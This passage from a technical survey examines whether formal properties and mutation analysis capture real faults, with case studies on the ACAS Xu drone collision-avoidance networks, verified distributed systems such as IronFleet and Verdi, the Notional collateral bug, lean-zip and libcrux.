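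Mutants created by changes before training were more realistic. They had the highest typical coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest typical overlap for 64. Ahmed and colleagues awarded ties to these mutants, which somewhat inflates the counts, but their statistical tests don't depend on that choice and also showed a clear difference.

Even these mutants were only loosely similar to the real faults. Most of DeepCrime's operations had a typical coupling above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6. Typical overlap was between 0.15 and 0.25, and it stayed below 0.20 for changes made after training. Both kinds of mutant were worst at imitating problems in the training data, where coupling and overlap were lower.

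In one case, the program had only twenty training examples. The network with the real fault was right about 60% of the time, while every DeepCrime mutant was always right, as was the corrected version. A test set could easily have detected this serious fault, but the mutants would not have revealed it. Ahmed and colleagues recommend checking, before any mutation, that the original network and its tests make it possible to detect a difference.

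For ordinary software, by contrast, Ahmed and colleagues recount that studies of Java projects and of Google's own code found that tests written to detect mutants also tend to detect real bugs. The evidence for networks is also thinner, because few real faults can be reproduced. One survey they cite reproduced only about 3% of the relevant bug reports and online questions, so the 86 faults may not be typical.

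### Why good prediction and poor resemblance can both be right

TEASMA's mutants are made by changing a network after training. Ahmed and colleagues found this kind of mutant less realistic, yet TEASMA's mutants predicted faults very well. The studies define "fault" differently. In TEASMA, a fault is a group of similar images that one trained network gets wrong. For Ahmed and colleagues, it is a mistake in a program or its data, which they identify by comparing the faulty version with the corrected one. A network can have hundreds of faults in TEASMA's sense even if nobody made a mistake in building it.

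The comparisons are also on different scales. TEASMA adds up hundreds of faults and all the mutants for each test set, then fits a curve relating the two totals. The curve can be accurate even if no single mutant resembles any single fault. The overlap measure matches one mutant with one fault and checks whether the same inputs reveal both. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe their mutants as a way to measure test sets and do not claim that individual mutants resemble human errors.

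A team that wants to know whether its list of properties has a gap near p = 7 needs a mutant that misbehaves there. It learns little from a correlation, across hundreds of lists, between rejecting more mutants and catching more faults. A high average also doesn't show whether the properties catch the rare failure they exist to prevent.

### Choosing fewer mutants

Because realistic mutants are so expensive, researchers have tried to make fewer of them. Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, give each mutant two scores. One is the overlap with a real fault. The other is resistance, which is high if few tests detect the mutant and if those tests detect few other mutants:

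resistance = (1 − average killing probability) × (1 − average share of mutants caught by the tests that catch this one)

For example, suppose one test in four always detects a mutant, and that test also catches half of all the mutants. The mutant's resistance is then 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375.

The researchers used three collections of real faults to learn which settings of DeepCrime's operations produce good mutants, then tested the selected settings on a fourth. These settings required up to 55.6% fewer mutants, while typical resistance and realism stayed about the same. Using fewer mutants saves a meaningful amount of computation when each one takes several training runs, but realism is still low, so the quality of the evidence does not improve.

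A mutant's resistance is also a poor indicator of how dangerous it is. Suppose we test the corridor policy by checking its action in each of the 27 states. Each of the 54 mutants differs from the trained policy in one state, so exactly one test detects it, and that test also detects the other mutant for the same state. Every mutant therefore has the same resistance, (26/27)², or about 0.93, even though only nine of them can collide.

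### Applying this to a policy

DeepCrime's mutation operators suit networks that learn from labelled examples. None of them changes a reward, a simulator or the starting conditions of training runs, since a classifier has none of these. These are likely places for mistakes when training a policy. An engineer could plant such mistakes, for instance by changing how gusts follow one another when training the Zeppelin controller, or by changing the corridor robot's penalty for braking.

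Retraining the policy with each change and rechecking the properties works only if ordinary training reliably produces policies that satisfy them. Nearly all of the Turtlebot networks violated at least one collision property, although nobody had planted a fault. If a mutant violates the same property, the engineer cannot tell whether the planted change caused the violation. The killing-probability formula counts a pair of original and mutant networks only if the original satisfies the property, so it would exclude nearly all of these networks for at least one collision property.

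Another difficulty is that most of the evidence from classifiers concerns single answers. Even with steering networks, Chen and colleagues tested one image at a time and compared each output with the correct one. A car that steers slightly wrong on one image may correct itself on the next or drift further towards the edge of the road. A score could therefore track wrong answers perfectly and still be a poor guide to crashes.

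Mutants of language-model agents, such as those with a changed set of tools, take less compute to create because they need no retraining. But researchers would need a collection of real faults with corrected versions, like the 86 for classifiers, to find out whether these mutants resemble the mistakes developers make when setting up such agents.

An experiment on property sets would also need to avoid the problem of size. Researchers could take several sets that constrain a policy equally often, score each one, and train policies with mistakes that real teams have made. For each set, they would keep the policies that satisfy it and count how many crash in long simulations. Property sets A and B for the corridor would suit this experiment because their mutation scores are equal and only B is adequate. For a realistic policy, each planted mistake would require several training runs, a proof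 for every property, and enough simulation to observe rare crashes. By comparison, the digit network that took DeepCrime more than 123 hours needed only the training and a set of labelled images.

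## Properties proved of collision-avoidance networks that still allowed collisions

A set of neural networks that steer drones away from other aircraft already provides part of what such an experiment needs. In 2017, researchers proved safety properties of these networks, and in 2022 another team searched them for collisions and found many.

### From a table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that detects approaching aircraft and tells the pilot how to avoid them. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and ACAS Xu is the version for drones. The networks that Teuber and colleagues checked advise a pilot to climb or descend, whereas ACAS Xu advises turns.

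The designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a table. For each combination of sensor readings, the table holds scores for five options: strong left, weak left, weak right, strong right and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. A weak turn changes the drone's heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers built an early prototype that replaces it with 45 small networks totalling less than 3 megabytes.

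Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores each of the five options, and the one with the lowest score becomes the advice.

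The networks only approximate the lookup table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) treats this as a concern for safety-critical use and proposes compressing the table in a different way.

### The ten properties and their results

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used the 45 networks to try out Reluplex, a new verifier, and wrote ten properties for it to check.

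| | When it applies | What it requires | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder very far away and much slower than the drone | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | all 45 | proved for 41, unresolved for 4 |
| 2 | Same as 1 | "Clear of conflict" does not get the worst score | the 36 used after a turn | proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3 | Intruder close, straight ahead, flying towards the drone | Do not advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all 42 |
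| 4 | Intruder close, straight ahead, flying away but slower | Do not advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved for all 42 |
| 5 | Intruder very close, approaching from the left | Advise strong right | 1 (after "clear of conflict", same altitude) | proved |
| 6 | Intruder distant, not ahead, flying the opposite way | Advise "clear of conflict" | the same network as 5 | proved |
| 7 | Always | Do not advise a strong turn | 1 (after "clear of conflict", 100 seconds) | unresolved |
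| 8 | Intruder behind, flying roughly the same way | Advise "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 (after weak left, 100 seconds) | violated |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, ahead on the right, flying the opposite way | Advise strong left | 1 (after weak right, 5 seconds) | proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away on the left, flying the opposite way | Advise "clear of conflict" | 1 (after strong left, 20 seconds) | proved |

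Each time in the table is the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Properties 3 and 4 leave out the three networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and that time is 60 seconds or more.

Reluplex checked 171 pairs of property and network. It proved that the property held in 130, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on 5. Katz and colleagues judged the violations of property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. Property 2 was therefore too strong. The violation of property 8 was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had also revealed this disagreement, and the team planned to retrain the network.

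Some results may need correcting. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that a rounding bug made Reluplex return false counterexamples for two safe networks. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) used an exact method to confirm that property 2 holds for the network used when the previous advisory was weak right and five seconds remain until loss of vertical separation.

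Katz and colleagues presented the ten properties as realistic properties for testing a verifier, not as a complete specification. They left the question of whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions for later work. Other researchers then adopted the properties as a standard test of verifier speed. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), each tool had about two minutes for each of 186 cases, some of which had originally taken days.

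### How much of the input space the properties cover

We can calculate input coverage from the published bounds. The networks accept distances up to 60,760 feet, any direction and relative heading, drone speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead and within about 0.04 radians of flying directly at the drone, with the drone at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. Its share of the input space is

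(300/60,760) × (0.12/2π) × (0.0416/2π) × (220/1,100) × (240/1,200) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁸

or about 1 part in 40 million. By the same method, property 5 covers about 1 part in 176 million and property 6 about 1 part in 2,000. Property 4 has no volume at all, because it requires the relative heading to be exactly zero.

Property 7 covers every input to its network but only rules out strong turns, so a network that always advised a weak left turn would satisfy it. Averaging input coverage over the 45 networks would give a score that came almost entirely from this property, which Reluplex could not prove.

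Four networks control the drone once it has started turning at the intruder's altitude. Only properties 3 and 4 restrict the advice these networks give, so the proofs don't cover which turn the networks advise outside that 1 part in 40 million. Properties 1 and 2 also apply to these networks, but they concern the score of one option. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, criticise property 1 for this reason and suggest requiring the advice itself to be "clear of conflict".

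The choice of speeds is also odd. Properties 1 to 4, the only ones checked on more than one network, apply only when the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more. That is about 670 miles per hour, just below the speed of sound at an airliner's cruising height.

### Searching backward from collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the whole system avoids collisions. They defined a collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice exactly and immediately, constant speeds for both aircraft, and an intruder that flies in a straight line.

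Their method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a limited set of values before passing them to the networks. A computer can then run the networks on every rounded input that matters, without analysing their internal structure. The search has four steps:

1. Divide all the collision states into groups, about 1.27 million in the first attempt.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and keep only the states in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
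3. Repeat until no earlier states remain or a path reaches a start with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles) apart.
4. Replay any such path on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, round more finely and search again.

The rounded system is safe if no path reaches a starting state. But the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also allowed collisions.

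The team then looked for conditions under which they could prove safety. They succeeded for every intruder speed when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, in a proof that took about 32 minutes. That proof applies to a system that rounds its inputs, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so a collision could in principle happen between checks. The team found another collision on the original networks when the drone flew at 950 to 1,000 feet per second.

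Properties 1 to 4 therefore concentrate on almost exactly the speeds at which the later search found no collisions.

Random simulation would probably have made the system look safer. An earlier evaluation had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size with random starting states under their own assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With the altitudes converging, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

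Nearly all the collisions found in simulation involved a slow drone and a very fast intruder. In 150 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, every collision involved an intruder flying at least 928 feet per second. The backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second, or about 266 miles per hour, and the drone at 76. This slower collision matters because a critic could dismiss many of the others as unrealistic, since their intruders fly faster than any airliner.

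### Collisions that the advice caused

In the most worrying case, the drone flew at 114 feet per second and an intruder approached from behind at 1,100. If the drone had held its course, the intruder would have crossed behind it and passed on its right, coming no closer than about 4,300 feet by our calculation from the published starting positions. Instead, the system advised a right turn when the intruder was 54,540 feet away. Over the next 54 seconds the drone turned almost 90 degrees, into the intruder's path, and the aircraft came within 254 feet of each other.

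None of the ten properties applies at any point in this run. The drone is too slow for properties 1 to 4, and properties 7 to 10 belong to networks for other altitudes. Properties 5 and 6 belong to the network that gave the first bad advice, and property 6 nearly forbids that advice. Katz and colleagues describe property 6 as requiring "clear of conflict" if the intruder is sufficiently far away. The distance, direction and speeds are within its bounds when the system first advises the turn. But the formal condition also requires the intruder's heading to be within 0.3 degrees of directly opposite the drone's, and here the headings differ by only 17 degrees.

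The heading condition restricts the property to intruders that are moving away. Without it, the property would be too strong, because a fast aircraft coming up from behind sometimes requires a turn. A better property would be based on whether the two straight courses pass at a safe distance, which depends on all five inputs together.

The collision at just below 1,000 feet per second also resulted from the system's advice. The drone and the intruder started at different altitudes and would reach the same altitude after 75 seconds. By our calculation, they would have been more than ten miles apart by then if the drone had flown straight. Instead, the system kept the drone turning right for 70 seconds, and the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they reached the same altitude.

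Bak and Tran trace the collision with the slower intruder to a different kind of fault. The networks represent directions as angles from −π to π, so directions just to either side of straight behind have values near opposite ends of that range. When the intruder crossed from one side to the other, the advice jumped from weak left to strong right, and a collision followed a few seconds later. A property requiring the same advice at −π and π might have exposed the jump, but none of the ten properties compares the advice for two inputs.

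Engineers often judge collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of simulated collisions with and without them. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

### Collisions that no advice could prevent

In another of Bak and Tran's cases, the drone flies at 140 feet per second and an intruder crosses its path at 1,113 feet per second. The system advises a weak right turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft still come within 309 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve the problem by allowing an earlier turn.

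The geometry suggests that the drone had time to avoid the intruder. When it received the first advice, it was about 6,200 feet from the intruder's line of flight. At the drone's speed, a strong turn follows a circle with a radius of 2,700 feet, so holding a strong turn in either direction would have kept it at least 2,500 feet from that line. The drone instead made a weak turn, which follows a circle twice as large, and this took it into the intruder's path.

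In other encounters, a collision really is unavoidable. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) analysed the same networks in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, assuming that the drone detects the intruder at 8,000 feet. In their model, the drone flies at 700 feet per second, the intruder flies at 600, and the first advice takes effect one second after detection. If the intruder appears dead ahead, flying straight at the drone, we can calculate that even with the strongest turn available, the two aircraft will come within about 485 feet of each other, which counts as a collision.

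No policy can meet a requirement that the drone never collide from any of these starts. The engineer has to exclude the starts from which no policy can avoid a collision, just as the corridor requirement has to exclude (8,2), where the robot cannot avoid the wall. But excluding too many starts would hide real faults. If every encounter between a slow drone and a fast intruder had been excluded as unavoidable, the analysis would have missed the collision in which the drone turned into the path of an aircraft that would have passed safely.

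A useful requirement also has to limit what the intruder may do because, as Bak and Tran note, the system can fail against a faster intruder that manoeuvres to hit the drone. RSS similarly limits how hard the car in front may brake.

### Proofs that cover part of the system

Clavière and colleagues proved that the drone stays safe for 90.3% of their starting states. They divided the starting states into 198,764 cells by the intruder's initial position and heading, and split cells further when a proof failed. Their analysis tracked every possible position over 20 seconds, including the moments between decisions, and took about 12 days.

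The proof failed for the other 9.7% of states, but this does not mean that the drone collides from them. The method computes regions larger than the aircraft can reach, so a region may overlap the danger zone even if no real path enters it. The proof succeeded for only about 75% of starting states when the intruder approached from the left or right, compared with 85% to 100% elsewhere. Clavière and colleagues suggest using the map of unproved states to decide when to switch to a more robust controller.

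This result is compatible with the collisions that Bak and Tran found. Clavière and colleagues fixed both speeds and started every run with the intruder 8,000 feet away and no turn in progress. In Bak and Tran's collision with the intruder from behind, the drone had already been turning right for 47 seconds when the intruder came within 8,000 feet, and both speeds were very different from those Clavière and colleagues used.

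To address the limits of the original ten properties, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues defined ten closed-loop ones. Each requires the drone to avoid a collision in an encounter where the two aircraft are on a collision course at the same altitude, with fixed speeds and some uncertainty about the drone's starting position. Two tools proved all ten. In one of the encounters, an intruder approaches from behind at 900 feet per second while the drone flies at 463. The networks' advice caused a collision in the same kind of encounter at other speeds. The researchers state that the ten encounters do not cover the whole state space.

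In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier proved the closed-loop safety of HorizontalCAS, a simpler system with smaller networks. The proof fixes the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes HorizontalCAS as a proof of concept inspired by early prototypes of ACAS X.

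| Analysis | Drone speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Where runs start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer | 200 | 185 | within a smaller range, simpler networks | proved safe |
| Clavière and colleagues | 700 | 600 | 8,000 ft apart, same altitude | proved safe from 90.3% of starts |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | ten fixed values | ten fixed values | ten small regions, same altitude | all ten proved safe |
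| Bak and Tran, inputs rounded | 1,000 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | more than 60,760 ft apart | proved safe at one-second checks |
| Bak and Tran, original networks | 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | more than 60,760 ft apart | collisions found |

Someone who read only the first four rows could easily conclude that the networks were close to safe.

### What the measures would have indicated in 2017

The properties that Reluplex proved do not meet the definition of adequacy, because the 45 networks satisfy them and still allow collisions. Katz and colleagues did not score their properties with any of the measures discussed earlier, but we can estimate from the published bounds what those measures would have shown.

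Measuring input coverage would have correctly warned the engineer that the properties were inadequate. For the network used when the aircraft are at the same altitude and the previous advice was "clear of conflict", the properties that restrict the advice cover only about 0.05% of inputs. But the measurement would not have shown which of the other inputs were dangerous. Adding more properties for distant, departing intruders would have raised coverage quickly without preventing any of the collisions described here.

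Only properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 specify which advice a network must give, and each covers a small region of one network's inputs. A completeness check would therefore have reported gaps almost everywhere, and the turn into the intruder's path would have been hard to find among the harmless choices that the properties also left open.

Mutation analysis would have had a similar result, with nearly every change to the advice surviving. An engineer could sort the survivors by simulating each one, but the unmodified system already collides in some random encounters, so an engineer who ran enough simulations to judge the mutants would probably have first found that the original was unsafe.

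Deriving the properties from a model of the aircraft's motion, as VerSAILLE does, would have addressed the danger of collision directly. Someone would first have to find and prove a control envelope for turns. The derived rule would have to forbid the last avoidable mistake in each of these collisions, so the verifier would have found at least one violation in every run.

The backward search used only the definition of a collision and simple equations of motion, so it needed no envelope or list of properties. It worked on these networks because they have just five inputs, and rounding the input values left few enough combinations to search. A camera image has thousands of pixels, and rounding their values in the same way would leave far too many.

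## Where verified software has failed and which checks would have noticed

The ten ACAS Xu properties did not constrain most of the networks' advice, so collisions could happen without violating any of them. Verified programs written by people have also failed without violating the properties proved about them. Others have failed because a proof relied on a false assumption or a broken tool, which better properties would not have prevented.

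### Four kinds of failure

In *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, Ji (2023) traces misplaced confidence in verified software to missing specifications, incorrect specifications, wrong assumptions about the environment, and flaws in the tools that compile or verify a program. All four problems can occur in the corridor.

| Kind of failure | Example in the corridor |
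|---|---|
| A missing property | No rule requires the robot to brake at (7,2) |
| A wrong or vacuous property | A rule requires braking at p = 8 only if the speed is above 2, which never happens |
| A false assumption about the surroundings | The model assumes that the brakes always work, but the floor is wet |
| A fault in the verifier or another trusted tool | The verifier crashes, and a script records the property as proved |

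The property set itself has failed only if a property is missing or wrong. If a wet floor makes the model false, the set may still be adequate under that model. If the verifier crashes, the set may be adequate, but nobody knows whether the robot's policy satisfies it. In these two cases, the engineer has to fix the model or the verifier rather than the properties.

The boundary is not always sharp, because engineers often write their assumptions about the surroundings into the specification. For example, several of the ten bugs that IronSpec helped find were in descriptions of what an attacker can do.

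### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The most thorough study of such failures, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), examined the research prototypes IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three are distributed systems, in which several computers keep shared data consistent even though messages get lost and machines crash. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single server. Chapar stores data under a weaker guarantee, that anyone who can see an update can also see the earlier updates it depends on.

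They read the code, specifications and documentation, and wrote tests for individual components. They also built a fuzzer, a program that automatically disturbs a system to find failures. It duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and made the operating system return errors. They also checked each system for bugs they had found in the others and for bugs already known from unverified systems.

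They found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Unverified connecting code | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |

(The paper's text refers to four tool bugs, but it describes only three.)

The connecting code, which the paper calls the shim layer, sits between the verified program and the network, disk and operating system. Five of its bugs involved communication, three involved the disk and three involved limits on size or memory. Verdi, for example, crashed when only part of a client request arrived, because it assumed that each request would arrive in one piece. It also erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its servers sent updates in a way that could drop or duplicate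 messages. A late duplicate could overwrite newer data, so a client could read a reply but not the request that had prompted it.

All 11 of these bugs came from false assumptions about the software's environment. One was in code generated from a verified program, where a function called itself once for each request a server had missed. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed. The proof was correct, but it did not cover the function's memory use.

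Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the verified protocols themselves, the rules by which the servers reach agreement. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. But protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to implement, so finding no mistakes in three of them is good evidence that the proofs prevented bugs in the parts they covered.

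### What the IronFleet and Chapar specifications left out

A client that gets no reply from a server will usually send its request again. The server should recognise the repeat and execute the request only once, or a single payment might go through twice. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification.

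IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug. They said they already knew about it and did not take the guarantee to include executing each request only once. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Whether a property is missing therefore depends on what users expect, and Fonseca and colleagues argue that users expect this one for most applications.

They then tested whether an automatic tool could have found the gap. Their tool uses a form of mutation analysis, disabling randomly chosen pieces of code and rerunning the verifier. It succeeded in all three functions they tried, after an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts respectively. The search was difficult because the tool had to make matching changes in IronFleet's code and in the separate protocol description that the verifier checks it against. A tool that made one change at a time would have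 missed the gap. The researchers also knew which functions to target.

A second test used only the specifications. The researchers combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that the result allowed a single counter operation to leave the counter at any value. A completeness check would detect this by finding two different results that the specification permits for the same request.

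The Chapar bug was a vacuous check in an example program. In the program, one user uploads a photo and then posts a message about it, and another user who sees the message should also be able to see the photo. Once the message had arrived, the program was supposed to check that the photo was there. Instead, it checked for the message again, so the check always passed. The developers agreed to correct it.

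### When the verifier approves everything

IronFleet's distribution included a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on startup. The build tool stopped reading the verifier's output before the message about the crash, then reported that the program had passed, even if the program contained a plainly false statement. A third fault made the verifier report success if a user interrupted it on Linux or macOS.

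Fonseca and colleagues recommend running verification tools on programs that should fail verification. Their simple tests of this kind detected the library mismatch and the build tool's mistake. Mutation analysis provides a similar test as a side effect, because if every mutant survives, the verifier may not be checking anything.

An earlier study of compilers also found bugs outside the verified parts. As Fonseca and colleagues recount, Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers in 2011 and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the original does. Goldweber and colleagues attribute two of CompCert's bugs to gaps in the specification. A completeness check looks for such gaps, but C deliberately leaves many behaviours undefined, so an engineer would have to pick out the accidental gaps from many intended ones.

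### A formal check aimed at the right bug

Notional Finance runs a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain. Users deposit collateral, and the contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, limits how much they can borrow against it. In January 2022, an outside researcher reported a way to make the contract count the same collateral twice. Immunefi's *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review* explains the steps:

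1. The attacker chooses a special currency for the account, such as ETH.
2. The attacker deposits another currency, such as DAI, and the contract adds DAI to its ordinary list of currencies held.
3. The attacker changes the special currency to DAI. The contract should now remove DAI from the ordinary list but does not.
4. The contract adds up the collateral and counts the DAI once as the special currency and once from the ordinary list.

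A deposit of 100 DAI would therefore count as 200. On a private copy of the blockchain, the researcher used this to drain all 26.2 million DAI from one market. Nobody lost money, because Notional disabled the code within an hour of the report. It later removed the option to change an account's special currency, and it paid the researcher 1 million dollars plus 100,000 of its own tokens.

Three audit firms had reviewed the faulty code. Notional's *Critical Bug Payout Report* adds that the code had also been through a formal check designed to detect this vulnerability, but human error made the check ineffective. Goldweber and colleagues explain that part of the specification was vacuous, so the proof passed despite the bug. They also cite a post-mortem whose title calls the failed property "a tautological invariant", a rule that is true whatever the program does.

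*Rule Sanity Checks*, from Certora, the company that verified the contract, describes an automatic check that can catch this mistake. The check flags any invariant that holds in every possible state, including states the program can never reach, so it would flag a tautology.

Mutation analysis should have caught it too, because a tautology rejects no mutants, but other properties may have rejected enough of them to produce a good overall score. An engineer would have to look at each property separately. The report described in Certora's *Gambit* makes this possible by showing which mutants each rule caught. According to Goldweber and colleagues, the Notional bug led Certora to look for ways to add such tests to verification.

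A derivation would start from the unsafe outcome, an account that borrows more than its collateral allows, and trace the sequences of transactions that could lead to it. This would have revealed the double counting only if the collateral was calculated from the deposits themselves. If the derivation had used the contract's own total, the doubled figure would have made the loan look safe.

### A compression library and its surroundings

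More recent failures come from software that AI systems wrote and proved. The library lean-zip compresses and decompresses files, and ten AI agents built it in Lean, a language in which programmers can write programs and proofs together. One of its main theorems covers any data smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

This theorem alone is weak because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also covers only compressed data that the library itself produced, and an attacker would send other data. The library's other proofs cover the compression format.

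kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it in 2026. The experimenter removed the proofs and documentation, so that Claude, the AI model that would search for faults, would not know that anyone had verified the code. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect memory errors, and tried the library on 105,823,818 inputs. It found no memory errors in the application code.

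However, it found two faults elsewhere. One was in the code that opens ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. An archive records the size of its contents, and the program set aside that much memory without checking the figure against the actual file. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes made it crash. A simple list of the parts of the library that had no theorems would have revealed this missing property.

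The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23, and the runtime then tries to read a huge amount of data into a space of 23 bytes. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. No property of lean-zip could have prevented it, because lean-zip's proofs assume that the runtime works.

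Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, also had a bug, which let a malicious program make it accept any theorem, even a false one. The release notes of Lean (2026) describe the fix, made in July. Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack worked only if the malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had easier ways to get false theorems accepted. The recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs was unaffected.

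### A safe rule that cancelled too much

Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, describes two failures that happened even though it had derived its main property from an outcome it wanted to prevent. Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before executing them, so they use a balance that is a few blocks old to decide whether a sender can pay the fee. To keep this safe, the execution program cancels most transactions that would cut into a reserve of 10 MON, the blockchain's currency. In 2025 the company proved, for a model of this design, that senders can pay the fee for every accepted transaction when it is executed.

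An internal review later found that the program was cancelling some transactions needlessly. The proved property allows this, because a program that charged every fee but cancelled everything else would satisfy it, just as a robot that always brakes never hits the wall. Category Labs says it should also have proved that the program cancels a transaction only when allowing it could leave some future transaction unable to pay. This second property uses the same derived rule in the opposite direction, to find restrictions that safety does not require.

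The second failure crashed one computer on a test network. Programmers had written the execution check after the proof was finished, and a change elsewhere in the code had altered what reading a balance meant. The model was safe, but the code no longer matched it. Category Labs says trying to prove that the code matched the model would have exposed the bug.

In June 2026, the company also tested whether an AI reviewer, Claude Opus 4.8, could find this bug. It repeatedly failed when given the faulty code and the design document. When the company gave it a formal specification of the function and asked it to sketch a proof, it missed the bug again and produced a false argument. It found the bug only when the company then asked explicitly for a counterexample. This is only one bug, but it suggests that writing a property down precisely can help even without a finished proof, provided that someone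 looks for ways to violate it.

### The libcrux dispute

In February 2026, Symbolic Software and Cryspen began a public argument about libcrux, a cryptographic library that Cryspen develops and partly verifies. Symbolic Software, the critic, also sells security services. Its paper *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) reports several faults and notes that libcrux silently produced wrong results on some platforms in late 2025.

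Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan writes that Cryspen always explains what it verifies, against which specifications and under what assumptions, and that it had begun revising its documentation to make the guarantees more precise. Symbolic Software quotes Bhargavan as saying that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

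Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* then reported two errors in the library's specification of ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging encryption keys that is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. It also reported that one of the proofs contained a false lemma stating that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit in one bit. Bhargavan's reply came before this report, so it doesn't address these errors.

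We can check one of the specification errors by hand. ML-KEM shortens numbers to d bits and later expands them again. The standard expands a shortened number y to 3329·y/2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can do this rounding by adding half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing by 2ᵈ and dropping the remainder. The specification that Symbolic Software quotes adds 1664 instead, which is correct only for shortening. With d = 10 and y = 0, it gives 1664/1024, which rounds down to 1 instead of the correct answer, 0.

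The other specification error was a missing conversion during encryption, which made the formula add numbers in two incompatible representations. Symbolic Software says the code that people run was correct in both cases.

Correct code can't satisfy a wrong specification, so a proof should have failed. Symbolic Software reports that the build system accepted the relevant parts without checking their proofs, although the documentation listed them as verified. If so, the simplest remedy was to run the proofs. Mutation analysis would also have exposed the problem, because every mutant in the unchecked parts would have survived.

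A completeness check would not have caught the error in the ML-KEM specification, because a formula with the wrong constant still gives exactly one answer for each input. A whole-system requirement that decrypting an encrypted message returns the original would have caught it, because with the conversion missing, the specified procedure would almost always return something else.

An independent account, flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, sides with the critics over Cryspen's handling of the reports, which included blocking the critic's account and closing the proposed fixes. The arithmetic is better evidence about the specification because anyone can repeat it. Symbolic Software (2026) also reports that in March, Cryspen corrected two faults in its code for ML-DSA, a related standard, and credited the finder. These corrections support those two findings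 but not the ones about ML-KEM.

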